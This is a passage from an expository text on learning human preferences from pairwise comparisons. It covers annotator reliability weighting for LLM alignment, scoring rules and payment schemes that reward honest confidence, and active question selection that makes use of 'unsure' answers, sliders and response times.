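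Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, had a dataset with real annotator identities. MultiPref contains 10,461 comparisons of chatbot responses by 227 people. Their method extends Dawid and Skene's to three answers (A, B or a tie), estimates each person's reliability from their agreement with others, and gives pairs more weight if reliable people agree about them. MultiPref also includes the annotators' own confidence ratings, so the researchers could compare inferred reliability with self-reports. They did this by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with DPO:

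| Treatment of the labels | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every annotator counts equally | 39.5% | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Remove the least confident pairs | 38.7% | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| Inferred reliability | 40.7% | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Inferred reliability did better on all three measures, but it was compared with a crude confidence filter that discarded pairs instead of weighting them and did not adjust for how each person used the scale. The researchers did not try combining inferred reliability with the confidence ratings. Their method also classified 29% of pairs as ties, up from 12%, and left them out of training, so some of its advantage may come from dropping close comparisons.

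The HelpSteer2 data do not identify annotators, so Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of annotations as a person, and most scores still improved. They see this as a sign that the positions capture real differences in behaviour, but this result, like the previous one, could also mean that much of the benefit has little to do with knowing who is reliable. In MultiPref, the lowest reliability scores belonged mostly to people who had labelled only a few pairs, which is the problem partial pooling addresses.

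Both methods infer a shared preference from individual answers. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that, for an algorithm seeking one preference model, legitimate disagreement is functionally the same as noise. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose judging each person against their own other ratings instead. They found cases where the same person had rated nearly identical prompts or exchanges, and counted a difference of at least 15 points out of 100 as inconsistent. This happened in 20% of the pairs in one dataset and 36% in another. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

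Removing inconsistent people can change what a model learns to prefer. When annotators rated how harmful prompts were, the more consistent half gave scores 13 points higher on average. Leaving out the most inconsistent people reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The consistent people may have thought harder about harm. But someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the measure may also favour people who use the scale that way. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting by consistency would produce a better reward model.

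These approaches differ most in how they treat someone with an unusual but steady taste:

| Evidence of reliability | Example | Effect on a steady minority taste |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own rating | Confidence weighting | Keeps its influence if the person feels sure |
| Agreement with other people | Huang and colleagues | Loses influence |
| Agreement with the model being trained | Cao and colleagues | Loses influence once the model follows the majority |
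| Agreement with the person's own answers | Ghafouri and colleagues | Keeps its influence |

### Paying for honest ratings

If confident answers have more influence or earn more money, people have a reason to exaggerate their confidence. A scoring rule removes this incentive by making the payment depend on both the rating and whether the answer was right. One common rule pays 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer and 1 − c² for a wrong one, where c is the reported confidence. Someone with a 70% chance of being right expects 0.79 if they report 0.70, but only 0.75 if they report 0.90. In general, the expected payment is highest when c equals the person's true belief.

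Paid workers on crowdsourcing sites also need a reason not to guess. Shah and Zhou (2016), in *Double or Nothing*, designed a payment scheme that encourages workers to answer only when they are sure enough and to skip otherwise. The employer chooses a confidence threshold T and hides some questions with known answers among the rest. In the simplest version of the rule, given in the slides for *Double or Nothing*, a worker who gets any of these test questions wrong is paid nothing. Otherwise, the worker receives a fixed amount multiplied by 1/T once for each test question answered correctly, and skipped questions don't change the payment.

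With the threshold T set at 0.5, each right answer doubles the payment and a wrong one reduces it to zero. Answering a test question multiplies a worker's expected payment by p/T, where p is their probability of being right, so a worker who wants to maximize expected pay should answer when p is above T and skip when it is below. Shah and Zhou prove that no other scheme does this while meeting a condition they call "no free lunch". *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012, since revised) restates the condition as requiring that a worker who gets every attempted test question wrong receive nothing. Shah and Zhou also extend the scheme to several levels of confidence.

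The guarantee depends on people caring only about their average payment. With T = 0.6 and five test questions, someone who answers all five correctly earns almost 13 times as much as someone who skips them all, but a single wrong answer reduces the payment to zero. Many people would dislike that gamble. If a worker values money by its square root, a standard way to model caution, they should answer only when their confidence is above √0.6, or about 0.77. A less cautious worker would answer at 0.65, so the two would use the scale differently under the same payment scheme. A payment rule also can't stop Ben from sincerely believing that he is right 90% of the time, though losing his pay might lead him to revise that belief.

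All these schemes need answers that someone can check, but nobody can check which vibration a person likes. Paying people for matching the majority would teach them to predict the majority. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers this problem for annotators who compare chatbot responses. The researchers assume that an annotator considers a share η of the pairs carefully and answers the rest at random, and they ask how a company could measure η and pay for it.

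The usual way to judge an annotator is to have an expert label some of the same pairs. Liu, Wang and colleagues show that, even under ideal conditions, a company would need to inspect 100 to 500 pairs to judge one annotator reasonably well for three of the four datasets they examined. It takes many pairs because a less careful annotator may agree with the expert almost as often as a careful one. If every pair split the population 70–30, for example, a fully careful annotator would agree with a typical expert 58% of the time, and one who is careful only 80% of the time would agree 56% of the time.

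One proposal is to show annotators some pairs twice and pay them for consistency. If a careful annotator gives the same answer 95% of the time, one who is careful with only 80% of pairs will do so 86% of the time, which makes the lack of care much easier to detect. A fixed bonus for passing a threshold is simple, but a payment that rises in proportion to the consistency score makes better use of the checks. Increasing the number of repeated pairs from 100 to 400 reduces the company's loss from not being able to observe effort directly to about a quarter of its former size with proportional pay, and to about 44% with the fixed bonus.

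How useful repeated pairs are depends on why people split 70–30. If 70% of people firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B, a careful person will repeat their answer. If everyone leans towards A but wavers, a careful person will repeat their answer only 58% of the time, and the repeats are no more informative than the expert. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports 68% repeat agreement, which suggests that wavering can be common. Careless annotators can also pass every check by always picking the longer response.

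Repeating questions would also let a developer use a scoring rule that pays people according to how well they predict whether they will give the same answer next week. But people can make their predictions come true by remembering what they said. A long gap, many similar questions and modest payments would reduce this problem.

### Who loses influence

Suppose 100 people help to train a shared chatbot. Sixty of them prefer short answers, with an average confidence of 0.65. The other 40 prefer long answers, with an average confidence of 0.90. Weighting each person's preference by 2c − 1, where c is their confidence, gives the first group a total weight of 18 and the second group 32. The chatbot will learn to give long answers, although most of its users prefer short ones.

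The 60 people are not wrong about anything, since this is a matter of taste, and they lose only because they are more hesitant or describe themselves more modestly. If the question were factual and the ratings were well calibrated, it could be right for the 40 confident people to prevail, because they would know something the others do not. Recalibration does not solve the problem, because it measures how reliably people report their preferences, and a person whose preferences waver still has to use the chatbot.

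Some groups may also lose more influence than others. In the survey by Hensher and colleagues, women and older people gave lower certainty ratings, so weighting by raw ratings would have given men and younger people more influence.

A simple remedy is to divide each of a person's weights by that person's average weight. Ana's weights of 0.2 and 0.8 become 0.4 and 1.6, Ben's 0.80 and 0.98 become 0.90 and 1.10, and all of Chloe's become 1. Everyone's answers then have an average weight of 1, and the ratings only shift influence between answers from the same person. If some people answer more questions than others, the developer can also divide each person's weights by their number of answers. However, a careless person then has as much influence as a careful one, so the developer may want to remove people who fail a basic attention check.

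In the chatbot example, this would restore the majority for short answers. It would not help people who are hesitant about a particular subject. Someone who is sure about recipes but unsure about medical advice would still lose influence over the medical answers and gain it over the recipes, even if the medical answers matter more to them.

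## Using the rating to choose the next question

An interactive learner can ask about only a small share of the possible pairs. Fifty vibrations make 1,225 pairs, but each person in the vibration study answered only 40 questions. The program therefore has to try to pick the questions it will learn the most from, and how it treats unsure answers affects which questions it picks.

### Expected information gain

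A program that always asks about the pair whose answer is hardest to predict tends to collect noise. Its prediction can be 50–50 either because it hasn't learned which option the person prefers, or because it has learned that they like both equally, in which case another answer would be random.

Expected information gain separates the two cases. The program takes its uncertainty about the answer and subtracts the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if it already knew the utility gap Δ:

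gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer given Δ).

H is the entropy, measured in bits. For two answers with probabilities p and 1 − p, it is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 for a coin toss and 0 for an answer the program can predict with certainty. In each of these three cases, the program gives A a 50% chance:

| What the program knows about Δ | Uncertainty about the answer | Uncertainty if it knew Δ | Expected gain |
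|---|---|---|---|
| It is 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| It is −1.5, 0 or 1.5, all equally likely | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| It is −4 or 4, both equally likely | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.87 |

Asking about the known tie would provide no new information. In the last row, the person will find the question easy whichever option they prefer, and their answer will remove almost all the uncertainty about which one that is.

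In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) used information gain to teach robots what people want. They compared it with volume removal, a popular method of choosing each question to eliminate as many wrong hypotheses as possible. Suppose a robot is learning how fast to move, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be the person's favourite. Under volume removal, the robot would split the range in half by asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1, a difference nobody can see. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a question offering the same option twice gets the best possible score under volume removal, although it gets the worst under information gain.

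They then tested both methods with real people. Fifteen participants judged a simulated car and a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and twelve judged the movements of a real robot arm. For each task, participants answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced each question. Participants rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the final behaviour the program learned from those questions.

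Participants in this study had to choose one of the two options and gave no confidence ratings. The program used a model of how people choose to predict which questions they would find easy, and Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that the method is only as good as that model. A confidence rating can show when such a prediction was wrong.

### How a program gets stuck on a near-tie

Choosing questions by information gain avoids a near-tie only once the program has identified it as one. For the pair in the middle row of the table, for example, Δ is equally likely to be −1.5, 0 or 1.5. The program offers the answers A, B and "unsure", and the person chooses "unsure".

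If the program discards the answer, each possibility keeps its 33% chance. The expected gain also stays the same, so if this pair was the best one to ask about, the program asks about it again.

The ordered model from earlier, with cut-points at ±0.5, gives "unsure" a probability of 0.245 if Δ is 0 and 0.150 if it is −1.5 or 1.5. The chance of a near-tie therefore rises to

0.245 / (0.245 + 0.150 + 0.150) = 45%.

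If the person keeps saying "unsure", the two programs drift further apart:

| "Unsure" answers so far | Chance of a near-tie if discarded | Chance of a near-tie in the ordered model | Expected gain from asking again in the ordered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 0.24 |
| 1 | 33% | 45% | 0.20 |
| 2 | 33% | 57% | 0.16 |
| 3 | 33% | 69% | 0.12 |

In a forced choice, a single vote for A would have left the chance of a near-tie at exactly 33%, because that vote has a probability of 50% if the options are nearly tied and also 50% on average across the other two possibilities. The vote shifts belief from "B is better" to "A is better" but gives no information about whether the two are close. A single "unsure" answer does give that information, and the discarding program throws it away.

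The more often a person says "unsure", the more time is wasted by the program that discards these answers. Someone who follows this ordered model says "unsure" about an exact tie 24% of the time, so the program needs about 1.3 questions for each answer it can use. If someone says "unsure" 80% of the time, it needs five. When the person finally picks an option, the program counts it as an ordinary vote, even though it may be a random guess.

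Giving unsure answers a low weight causes a milder form of the same problem. The program in the vibration study treated unsure answers as noisier, so they reduced its uncertainty about the vibrations less, and it was more likely to ask about those vibrations again. *Towards Uncertainty Unification* (2025) addresses this more directly. It also uses a Gaussian process, but lets a person's uncertainty affect both the estimated utilities and the program's uncertainty about them. It includes a calibration step for each user, which matters because a program that misreads how someone uses the confidence scale will also ask them the wrong questions.

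In simulations by Bıyık and colleagues, learning from "about equal" answers worked better than simply banning repeated questions in three of four tasks, and made very little difference in the fourth. The simulated people could give this answer under a model identical to the ordered one, with cut-points at ±1. One version of the program learned from these answers, while the other ignored them and removed the pair from its list so that it could not ask again. The second version could not get stuck repeating a question, so the improvement came from the information in the answers.

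The simulated people followed the program's model exactly, though, so their "about equal" answers were bound to be informative. In another simulation, each person had a different threshold for answering "about equal", which the program had to estimate. The program learned preferences more slowly than when it was given the threshold, but still faster than with forced choices.

### CLAUS

Holladay, Javdani and colleagues (2016) had already tried a similar idea with real people in *Active Comparison Based Learning Incorporating User Uncertainty and Noise*. Their program, CLAUS (Comparison Learning Algorithm for Uncertain Situations), learns a cost function that assigns lower numbers to better options.

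CLAUS starts with a list of possible cost functions and pairs each of them with several possible thresholds, ε. Under the hypothesis (c, ε), the person is uncertain between x and y when

|c(x) − c(y)| < ε.

The threshold allows for people who use the middle answer differently, much as personal cut-points do in the ordered model.

The program only needs to find the right cost function, so hypotheses that share a cost function but have different thresholds count as one group. CLAUS chooses its questions with a method that Golovin, Krause and Ray published in 2010. The method draws a line between every two hypotheses from different groups and weights the line by the product of their probabilities. Each answer makes some hypotheses less likely, which lowers the weights of the lines attached to them. CLAUS asks the question with the largest expected reduction in total weight.

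Suppose two cost functions and two thresholds give four equally likely hypotheses and four lines. If people answered without noise, a question that revealed the cost function would cut all four lines, while one that revealed only the threshold would cut three and leave both cost functions possible. CLAUS would therefore ask the first question.

People do make mistakes, and CLAUS assumes that they make more of them when the costs are close. Holladay and colleagues give the three answers probabilities in proportion to

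- exp(−γ[c(x) − c(y)]) for x,
- exp(−γ[c(y) − c(x)]) for y,
- exp(−[c(x) − c(y)]² / ε²) for "about equal",

where a higher γ means more consistent choices. With γ and ε both set to 1, a person whose costs differ by 1 picks the better option 79% of the time, the worse one 11% of the time, and "about equal" 11% of the time.

Under these formulas, the probability that the person says "about equal" is never more than a third, whatever their threshold. It reaches a third when the two options have the same cost, because all three expressions then equal 1. The answer is still evidence that the costs are close, since in this example it is about three times as likely at a difference of 0 as at a difference of 1. But the model would fit badly if someone reliably called identical options equal.

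To test CLAUS, the researchers needed a task with a known cost function, so they showed people two lines and asked which was longer. They first compared two labels for the middle answer, "I am not sure" and "About equal", because they suspected the wording would affect performance. They used "About equal" in the main test, which compared the three-answer format with forced choices. That label fits the model better because it describes the lines, while "I am not sure" may describe the person answering.

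CLAUS needed fewer questions than algorithms that force people to choose, and it was nearly as accurate. In *Active Learning*, a set of lecture slides for a Stanford course, Sharkov, Ahmad and Jeewajee add that the reduction was larger when CLAUS considered more thresholds.

The line test supports the idea under favourable conditions. People can see everything they need to compare two lines, so when they hesitate, the lines are probably close in length. Someone comparing two robot movements may hesitate because they don't know what the robot is trying to do, and CLAUS would then wrongly treat the movements as about equally good.

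### People who answer only when they are sure

Kazemi, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Comparison Based Learning from Weak Oracles*, studied a simpler arrangement, in which people answer only when they are sure and otherwise say "?". The program uses comparisons to find which object in a collection the person has in mind. The researchers offer two algorithms, one with better theoretical guarantees and one that needs less information about how similar the objects are to one another.

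*Comparison Based Learning from Weak Oracles* leaves the effect of wrong answers for future work, but a search that permanently rules out objects cannot recover from one. If each answer halves the number of candidates, ten answers can find one vibration among a thousand. When sure answers are right 98% of the time, all ten will be right in 82% of searches. At 92%, the earlier estimate for snack choices in general, that falls to 43%. A confident mistake can rule out the target, while a "?" uses up one question. A program that keeps a probability for every candidate is slower but can recover from mistakes.

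### Sliders

*Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) replaces the middle answer with a continuous slider, which people can set anywhere from −1 (strongly prefer one option) to 1 (strongly prefer the other). The slider measures strength of preference, but the program uses a setting near the middle much as the ordered model uses an unsure answer, as evidence that the options are close.

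In the model, the marker's distance from the middle is proportional to the utility gap until the gap is large enough that the person considers the preference strong and moves the marker all the way to the end. That threshold differs between people, so the program learns it along with each person's preferences. Random noise then shifts the marker.

The researchers simulated a driving task with 284 artificial users and compared the slider with the three answers A, B and "about equal". They measured how closely the learned priorities matched the true ones after 20 questions, where 1 is a perfect match:

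| How the program chose questions | Three answers | Slider |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Maximum regret | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Information gain | 0.77 | 0.86 |

The slider helped about as much as choosing questions well. Scores with the slider and random questions were almost the same as scores with three answer options and questions chosen by information gain.

Maximum regret is another way to choose questions. The program picks two options, each ideal for some plausible user, so that recommending one to a user who wanted the other would do the most harm. With three answers, this method learned people's priorities less well than information gain did, but both methods found routes that earned 97% of the best possible reward. If a program only has to make a good recommendation, it can move on after an "unsure" answer instead of asking more about a near-tie, because choosing the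 wrong one of two nearly equal options does the person little harm.

Wilde and colleagues also ran two user studies, with 18 and 14 participants, in which people watched videos of a robot serving a drink. The movements differed in the drink, the path around a pan, the pan's orientation, the height and the speed. Participants answered ten questions in each format, and the program then predicted where they would place the slider on ten new pairs. It predicted better after training on slider answers, whether it chose its questions at random or by information gain. This test favours the slider, because three-option answers contain little information about how far a person moves the marker.

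People rated the robot's final learned movement about equally highly with both formats. They found the three answers slightly easier to use than the slider and did not find the slider more expressive.

Their answers were also much noisier than the simulated ones. The simulation used noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, but the researchers chose 0.35 for real people based on pilot trials. At that level, someone who means to put the marker in the middle will miss by more than 0.35 about a third of the time. The simulation therefore probably overstates the gains, though the better predictions suggest that real slider answers are still informative.

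### Asking which pair is easier

A program can also learn about confidence without a scale. In *Comparing Comparisons*, Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2024) show people two pairs, ask which is easier to compare, and then ask them to choose between the options in that pair only. The program infers that the easier pair has the larger utility gap. The researchers report promising results on reinforcement-learning benchmarks, with faster learning and questions that are easier for people.

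This avoids the problem with Ben, who rated nearly everything at 0.90 or above. He may be overconfident about both pairs, but he can still say which was easier to judge.

The disadvantage is that people have to inspect four options to make one choice. Suppose both pairs have the three possible gaps from the earlier example. Two ordinary choices provide 0.42 bits of information in total. The easier-pair format provides 0.72 bits if the person always identifies the easier pair correctly, but only 0.38 if they do so 80% of the time. They have to identify it correctly about 84% of the time for the format to match two ordinary choices.

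For programs that sort items into two classes, *Active Classification with Uncertainty Comparison Queries* (2020) proposes a related question, asking people which of two items has the more uncertain label. A label is most uncertain when the item has a 50% chance of belonging to each class. The analysis allows for people sometimes answering wrongly.

An easier comparison doesn't always mean a larger utility gap. The traveller from the first section would find it easier to compare two ticket prices than two routes through an unfamiliar country, even if the routes differ far more in value. In discussing how to choose pairs, Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* that people give ambiguous, low-confidence answers both when two items are nearly identical and when they are entirely dissimilar.

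The second case is a problem for a program that treats every unsure answer as a near-tie. A slow, strong vibration and a quick, faint one differ in so many ways that a person may not know how to compare them, so their uncertainty is weak evidence of a near-tie. Asking about pairs that differ clearly in only one or two respects could reduce the problem. Bıyık and colleagues tried something like this by giving each question a penalty, which was smaller if one feature differed much more than the others.

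### Spending a fixed amount of time

Most of these experiments count questions, but people care about how long the whole session takes. In the vibration study, a round took about 19 seconds, including the rating. If the rating took three of those seconds, a participant could have made 47 comparisons without ratings in the time needed for 40 with them.

Using the Fisher information from earlier, which adds up over independent answers, this is how much the program could learn about one pair's utility gap in that time:

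| Use of the time | Questions | True gap 0 | True gap 1 | True gap 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 47 | 11.8 | 9.2 | 4.9 |
| Choices and response times | 47 | 11.8 | 10.9 | 8.9 |
| Choices and accurate two-level ratings | 40 | 11.8 | 10.0 | 6.0 |
| Choices and two-level ratings, 30% of them wrong | 40 | 10.2 | 8.1 | 4.3 |
| Choices and accurate five-level ratings | 40 | 13.2 | 13.0 | 12.7 |

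For a tie, the program learns no more with accurate two-level ratings than it would without ratings. If 30% of the ratings are wrong, it learns less at every gap than it would without them. The five-level scale does best at every gap, but this assumes that people can always place their feeling in exactly the right band. The noise in Wilde and colleagues' slider answers makes that hard to believe.

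The balance also depends on how long people take to inspect the options. Comparing two long chatbot responses may take two minutes, so a three-second rating adds very little time. If a person can compare two pictures in two seconds, the same rating would take longer than the choice.

#### Response time

Response time costs the person nothing, and Uggeldahl and colleagues found it a better sign of certainty than eye movements.

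The figures for response time in the table come from the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of how people make quick decisions. The person's leaning towards A or B wanders randomly but drifts towards the better option, and they answer when it reaches a fixed limit on either side. The probability of choosing A is σ(Δ), as in the Bradley–Terry model, and answers come faster when the gap is large. If the program knows the limit and can time the decision exactly, each answer has a Fisher information of

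tanh(Δ/2) / (2Δ),

compared with σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)) for the choice alone. At a gap of 2, this is 0.190 instead of 0.105. As the gap approaches zero, both approach 0.25, so response time adds nothing to the estimate of a tie. A person takes equally long on average whether A is slightly better or slightly worse, so the time can't show which way they lean.

Response time can in principle help the program identify close pairs, but the signal is weak. In this model, someone with a gap of 1.5 decides only 15% faster on average than someone with no preference. Reading speed, the length of the options and interruptions could easily hide that difference. Timing is most promising for short, simple options that everyone takes about the same time to inspect. A program that uses it should treat a slow answer as evidence about Δ, as the ordered model does with an unsure rating. Giving slow answers less weight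 would bring back the same loop.

#### Repeating a question or asking a new one

After an unsure answer, the program would learn more from a first answer about another equally uncertain pair than from a second answer about the same pair. In the example with gaps of −1.5, 0 and 1.5, a first answer provides 0.21 bits of information. If the person chooses A, an independent second answer about the same pair provides 0.16 bits. An answer about another pair may also improve the program's estimates for similar options.

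People also remember what they said. If the person repeats their earlier answer from memory half the time, the second answer provides only 0.06 bits of information. Repeating a question immediately is therefore usually a poor way to learn about that pair. Repeats are more useful for checking how far to trust the person's ratings.

#### When to stop

Every question takes time, so the program should stop at some point. Bıyık and colleagues give each question a penalty, subtract it from the expected information gain, and prove that the program should stop when the result is negative for even the best remaining question. The developer has to decide how many bits a question must provide to be worth the person's time. Bıyık and colleagues set this number using 100 simulated users and tested it on 100 others, and the program stopped close to the best point.

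The rule needs accurate estimates of the gain. Suppose a question must have an expected gain of at least 0.15 bits. In the earlier example, the program with the ordered model would drop the pair after three "unsure" answers, when the expected gain has fallen to 0.12 bits. The program that discards those answers would keep asking about the pair, because its estimate would still be 0.21 bits.
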